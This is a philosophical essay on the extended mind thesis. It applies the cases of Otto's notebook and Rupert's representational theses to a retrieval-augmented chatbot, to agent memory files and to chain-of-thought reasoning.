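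In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa say they have no good reason to think that a cognitive state must consist entirely of non-derived representations. Otto's belief might then have an inner part with non-derived content and an outer part made of ink. Their requirement of non-derived content would not exclude the ink, so they have to rely on the difference in causal processes, which brings them close to Rupert's objection.

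### Inherited content and derived content

It may seem inconsistent to accept inherited content inside the brain but reject the notebook because its content comes from elsewhere.

The answer depends on what "derived" means. An article about Adams and Aizawa's later book, the University of Delaware's *Prof's book examines where thought begins and ends*, describes an original meaning "that is not derived from other things". Taken literally, this would exclude inherited content too, so some brain states would not be cognitive. But the article adds that non-derived meaning will have a causal explanation. Adams and Aizawa's paper also distinguishes derived from non-derived content by whether it depends on convention. Nobody agreed that a vehicle *r* in someone's brain should stand for whatever the vehicle *s* stands for, so *r* can inherit its content from *s* and still meet the paper's requirement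 of non-derived content. One can therefore consistently accept inherited content inside the brain and exclude the notebook.

The reason for doing so is less clear. The usual argument for non-derived content is that conventions can't be the original source of content, but inheritance can't be either. The ink and *r* can each have content as long as something else is the source, so this argument gives no reason to treat them differently.

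A small change to the example makes the exclusion look even less important. Suppose Otto has opened his notebook to the museum page so often that the spine has bent and the book now falls open there. He hasn't noticed the bend, but it gets him to the museum sooner, and each successful trip bends the spine a little more. Nobody gave the bend a meaning, but on a theory like Shea's, on which learning with feedback can give a state its function, it might have non-derived content, perhaps that this is the page Otto needs. It would be strange if the bend were part of Otto's mind while the address on the page was not. Excluding both would require a reason unrelated to convention, such as Rupert's requirement of integration.

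### Would the notes make Otto's mind massively representational?

If we set these objections aside and count the notes as part of Otto's mind, we can ask which of Rupert's four theses they help satisfy.

Otto's notes give the number thesis almost no support. A 200-page notebook with 20 entries per page contains 4,000 entries. If Otto's brain holds three million basic representations, which is only a hundred for each word he knows, the notebook adds about 0.13%. The entries are also not basic representations, because Otto builds them out of English words.

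Otto is also a poor example for the redundancy thesis. He writes addresses down because he can't remember them, so his notebook usually holds his only lasting vehicle for a given fact. If he copied an address onto five pages and used the copies in the same way, Drayson would count them as realizers of one vehicle. Inga would be a better example if she kept a notebook. She would have one vehicle in her memory and another on paper, and they would be distinct by Drayson's standard because she would have to read one but could recall the other.

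Internal externalism fits the notes surprisingly well. When Inga writes down an address from memory, the note takes its content from a state in her brain, and when she reads it a year later, a new state in her brain takes its content from the note. An entry reading "see page 40" works like the pointer in a phone's memory. But Rupert requires the note and the brain states to be linked by the same sort of relation that ties vehicles to the world, and the note's content depends on Inga's intention to write an address and on the conventions of English. The bend in the spine would meet his requirement more easily than the writing does.

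That leaves the coordination thesis, which requires the notes to act together with inner vehicles. Otto's notebook is closed most of the time. When he opens it, the writing activates states in his visual system, and those states guide his walk.

Suppose Inga half remembers an address and answers faster when she can see her note. The note may help only by activating further representations in her brain. In the experiments on touch, people felt more when they could see their arm, and nobody needed to count the arm itself as a representation to explain this. Rupert could explain Inga's improvement in the same way, by counting only the representations in her head.

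A defender of the notebook can object that inner vehicles also help only by affecting other vehicles. But in the working-memory loop the effects run both ways, whereas a page does not change when Otto thinks about what is written on it.

Writing comes closer to such a loop. Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best on paper, where her draft and her thoughts change each other. Yet the draft helps her largely because it holds things she isn't currently thinking. A draft that only repeated her thoughts would be more redundant and less useful. So the cases in which paper and brain work together most closely are mostly not cases of duplication, which is what the coordination thesis is about.

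### A chatbot with a library

Engineers can give a language model something like Otto's notebook. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about the philosophy of Andy Clark, who is one of the paper's authors. It draws on 58 of his publications, nearly a million words in all. The engineers' method is *retrieval-augmented generation*, which leaves the model's weights as they are and supplies it with relevant text each time someone asks a question. It works as follows:

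1. The researchers removed items such as footnotes and reference lists, and divided the text in two ways, into 7,931 paragraphs and into 1,086 longer sections.
2. A separate model turned each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings have similar lists. The researchers stored the pieces and their lists in an online database.
3. When a user types a question, a program called the Digital Andy App has the same model turn the question into a list of numbers.
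4. The app compares this list, *q*, with the list for each stored piece, *c*:

distance = (*q*₁ − *c*₁)² + (*q*₂ − *c*₂)² + … + (*q*₁₅₃₆ − *c*₁₅₃₆)²

5. The app takes the closest 20 paragraphs or 5 sections and puts them into a prompt, together with the question and an instruction to use them.
6. A version of GPT-3.5, which the app has also told to answer as Andy Clark, writes the reply.

The model therefore never receives the whole library at once. Twenty paragraphs of average length come to about 3,100 tokens, or 0.25% of the text.

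In December 2023, Smart and colleagues asked the system 20 questions. Without the library or the instruction to answer as Clark, the model could not explain his term "wideware", and when asked who Otto was, it gave the name's Germanic origin. With the library, it answered both questions well. For some other questions, the results depended on the size of the passages being searched. For a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, the search through paragraphs found a passage that mentions the cat, but the search through sections missed it. Smart and colleagues explain that the list of numbers representing a long section tends to obscure its details.

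They also told the model to answer as Clark but didn't give it the library. It answered the questions about wideware and Otto correctly, so it must have learned about Clark's work in training.

### Two copies of Clark's philosophy

Digital Andy's model already contains some of what is in the library, an overlap that Smart and colleagues call the *redundancy problem*. In Otto's case, readers usually assume that his brain has no record of the museum's address. The overlap might mean that the library does not function as a memory.

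They answer by giving Inga a notebook too. If she looks up the address and acts on it, her notebook guides her just as Otto's guides him, even though she could have remembered the address. Likewise, a person who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper even if she could have done it in her head. What matters is whether the model uses the retrieved text. Some evidence suggests that it does. For example, Clark connects the "Dark Room Problem" to the theory that the brain predicts its own inputs, and the model mentioned this connection only when it had the library.

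The overlap among Digital Andy's representations is attractive on Rupert's view. Digital Andy has vehicles for some of Clark's ideas in both its weights and its library, more than Otto has for the museum. The researchers divided the text in two ways, so most sentences are also in the database twice. Each piece is stored with a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The app uses the list to search and the text to build a prompt, so by Drayson's standard the list and the text are distinct vehicles with overlapping content.

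It is much less clear that the duplicates act together. Smart and colleagues judged informally that the answers were better with the library, but much of the improvement may have come from facts the model lacked, like the name of Clark's cat. To test the coordination thesis, researchers would have to choose facts the model can already produce without the library, put one, five or twenty passages stating the same fact into the prompt, and see whether more passages make its answers more reliable.

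### Who opens the notebook

Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system because of the *agency problem*. Otto decides to look in his notebook, but Digital Andy's model doesn't decide to search the library and receives whatever the app has found. The app accepts the question, searches, writes the prompt, sends it to the model and displays the reply. One could therefore just as well say that the model is part of the app's extended system as that the library is part of the model's. Smart and colleagues present this conclusion as the view of the lead author, Smart, and add that the three do not all agree about how much the agency problem matters.

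Smart and colleagues asked the chatbot Digital Andy about a related case, in which someone called George looks things up for Otto. Digital Andy replied that Otto's mind could still extend to the information. Smart and colleagues accept this only if George is responding to Otto's requests or anticipating his needs, and the app does neither for the model.

The agency problem seems weaker than their verdict suggests, because people do not decide to retrieve most of their own memories. A smell can remind Inga of a holiday without her deciding to remember it. The memory is still hers, presumably because the process that retrieved it belongs to the same system as the rest of her mind. So who starts the search may matter less than where the system ends. A person's body provides at least a starting point for deciding where that is, but software has no equivalent. Smart and colleagues first use "Digital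 Andy" for the model together with the retrieved text, and later for the model alone. If we also include the app and the database, the system is searching its own database, and nothing about it is extended.

Smart and colleagues say that a different design would avoid the agency problem. In *active* retrieval, the model starts answering from its weights and searches the database only if its word probabilities suggest that the answer will be poor. They also point to *agentic* models, which can search the web or call on other programs without an explicit instruction. They do not conclude that such systems have extended minds, but they say that we would then have to decide whether to apply the idea to machines or keep it for living things.

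### Memory files

Many agents built on language models now work in roughly this way. When a job is too long for the model to process at once, the model writes notes to a file about what it has done and what remains, and reads them when it starts again. Goldstein and Levinstein thought the lack of memory between sessions counted against attributing beliefs to such programs. A memory file partly removes that difficulty. It also resembles Otto's notebook more closely than Digital Andy's library does, because the model itself writes the notes and can retrieve them.

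Clark and Chalmers's four conditions give different results for the three stores:

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Digital Andy's library | An agent's memory file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used whenever relevant | Almost always | Always, because the app searches it | Depends on the program and the model |
| Easily available | Yes | Only the passages that the search finds | Usually, if the file is short |
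| Automatically accepted | Yes | The prompt tells the model to use it | Probably, unless something looks wrong |
| Accepted in the past, and there for that reason | Yes | No, since Clark wrote it for other readers | Perhaps, if an earlier session counts as the same agent |

The last row is the hardest to settle. Otto is the same man who wrote the note, but if each session is a separate agent, as some philosophers suggest, then a later session is trusting notes that a different agent wrote. A model can also save a thousand search results with one command, as in Rupert's example of the single key, and those results would be in the file without any session having accepted them.

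Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and they leave the question open. Either way, he would act on the entry because he accepts the notebook's contents automatically. An agent that does the same with its memory file would also act on a false note.

Rupert's criterion is difficult to apply to an agent because its two parts can pick out different things. The requirement to contribute widely to what the agent does seems to favour the weights, since they contribute to everything and the file only to some of it. But the criterion also requires a system that persists, and the file can outlast the weights. Smart and colleagues report that Digital Andy works just as well with newer models in place of GPT-3.5, because the library does not depend on a particular model. An agent's developers could similarly replace the model halfway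 through a job and keep the notes. In people, the two parts pick out the same thing, because nobody can replace Otto's brain and leave him with his notebook.

A memory file can't be the first reason to attribute beliefs to an agent. In the argument about Otto, his note counts as a belief because it does the same job as a belief that Inga clearly has. Philosophers still disagree about whether any inner state of a language model does that job. For readers who doubt that any does, Smart and colleagues suggest speaking of extended *computation*, which leaves open whether anything mental is involved.

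### Written reasoning

Language models also write for their own use over a much shorter period. Before answering a hard question, a model may write out a *chain of thought*, a series of steps that it uses to produce the answer. This resembles long multiplication on paper, where a person writes down a digit to carry later. The model is more closely connected to these steps than Otto is to his notebook, because it can draw on them again each time it generates a token.

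Chalmers notes in his work on thought logging that a chain of thought can be unfaithful and incomplete. The model may have reached its answer in some other way, and the chain may leave out steps that mattered. For example, in the 2026 experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model relied on an inner state for "spider" to work out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, without writing the word.

A chain of thought might be part of a model's thinking even if it describes that thinking poorly. When a person multiplies on paper, the digit she carries helps her get the right product, but it doesn't describe what her brain is doing. A written explanation could also describe the inner steps accurately and have no effect on the answer. Lindsey has good reason to exclude written reasoning from introspection, since anyone can read the text and the model has no special access to it. But the text might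 still be part of the model's reasoning, just as Otto relies on his notebook even though other people can read it.

Researchers can test whether a written step affects a model's answer. Suppose a model writes "the animal is a spider" before it gives the number of legs. They could change the written word to "ant", replace the inner state for "spider", or do both. If the answer stays at 8 when they change only the written word, the model was not relying on it. If either change alone lowers the model's score for 8 a little, and both together lower it much more, then the written and internal representations are supporting the same answer, as the coordination thesis requires. The researchers would have to check that the written word was not acting only by reactivating the inner state, as Inga's note may do when she reads it. An auditor could use the same experiment, because a written step that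 makes no difference to the answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it.
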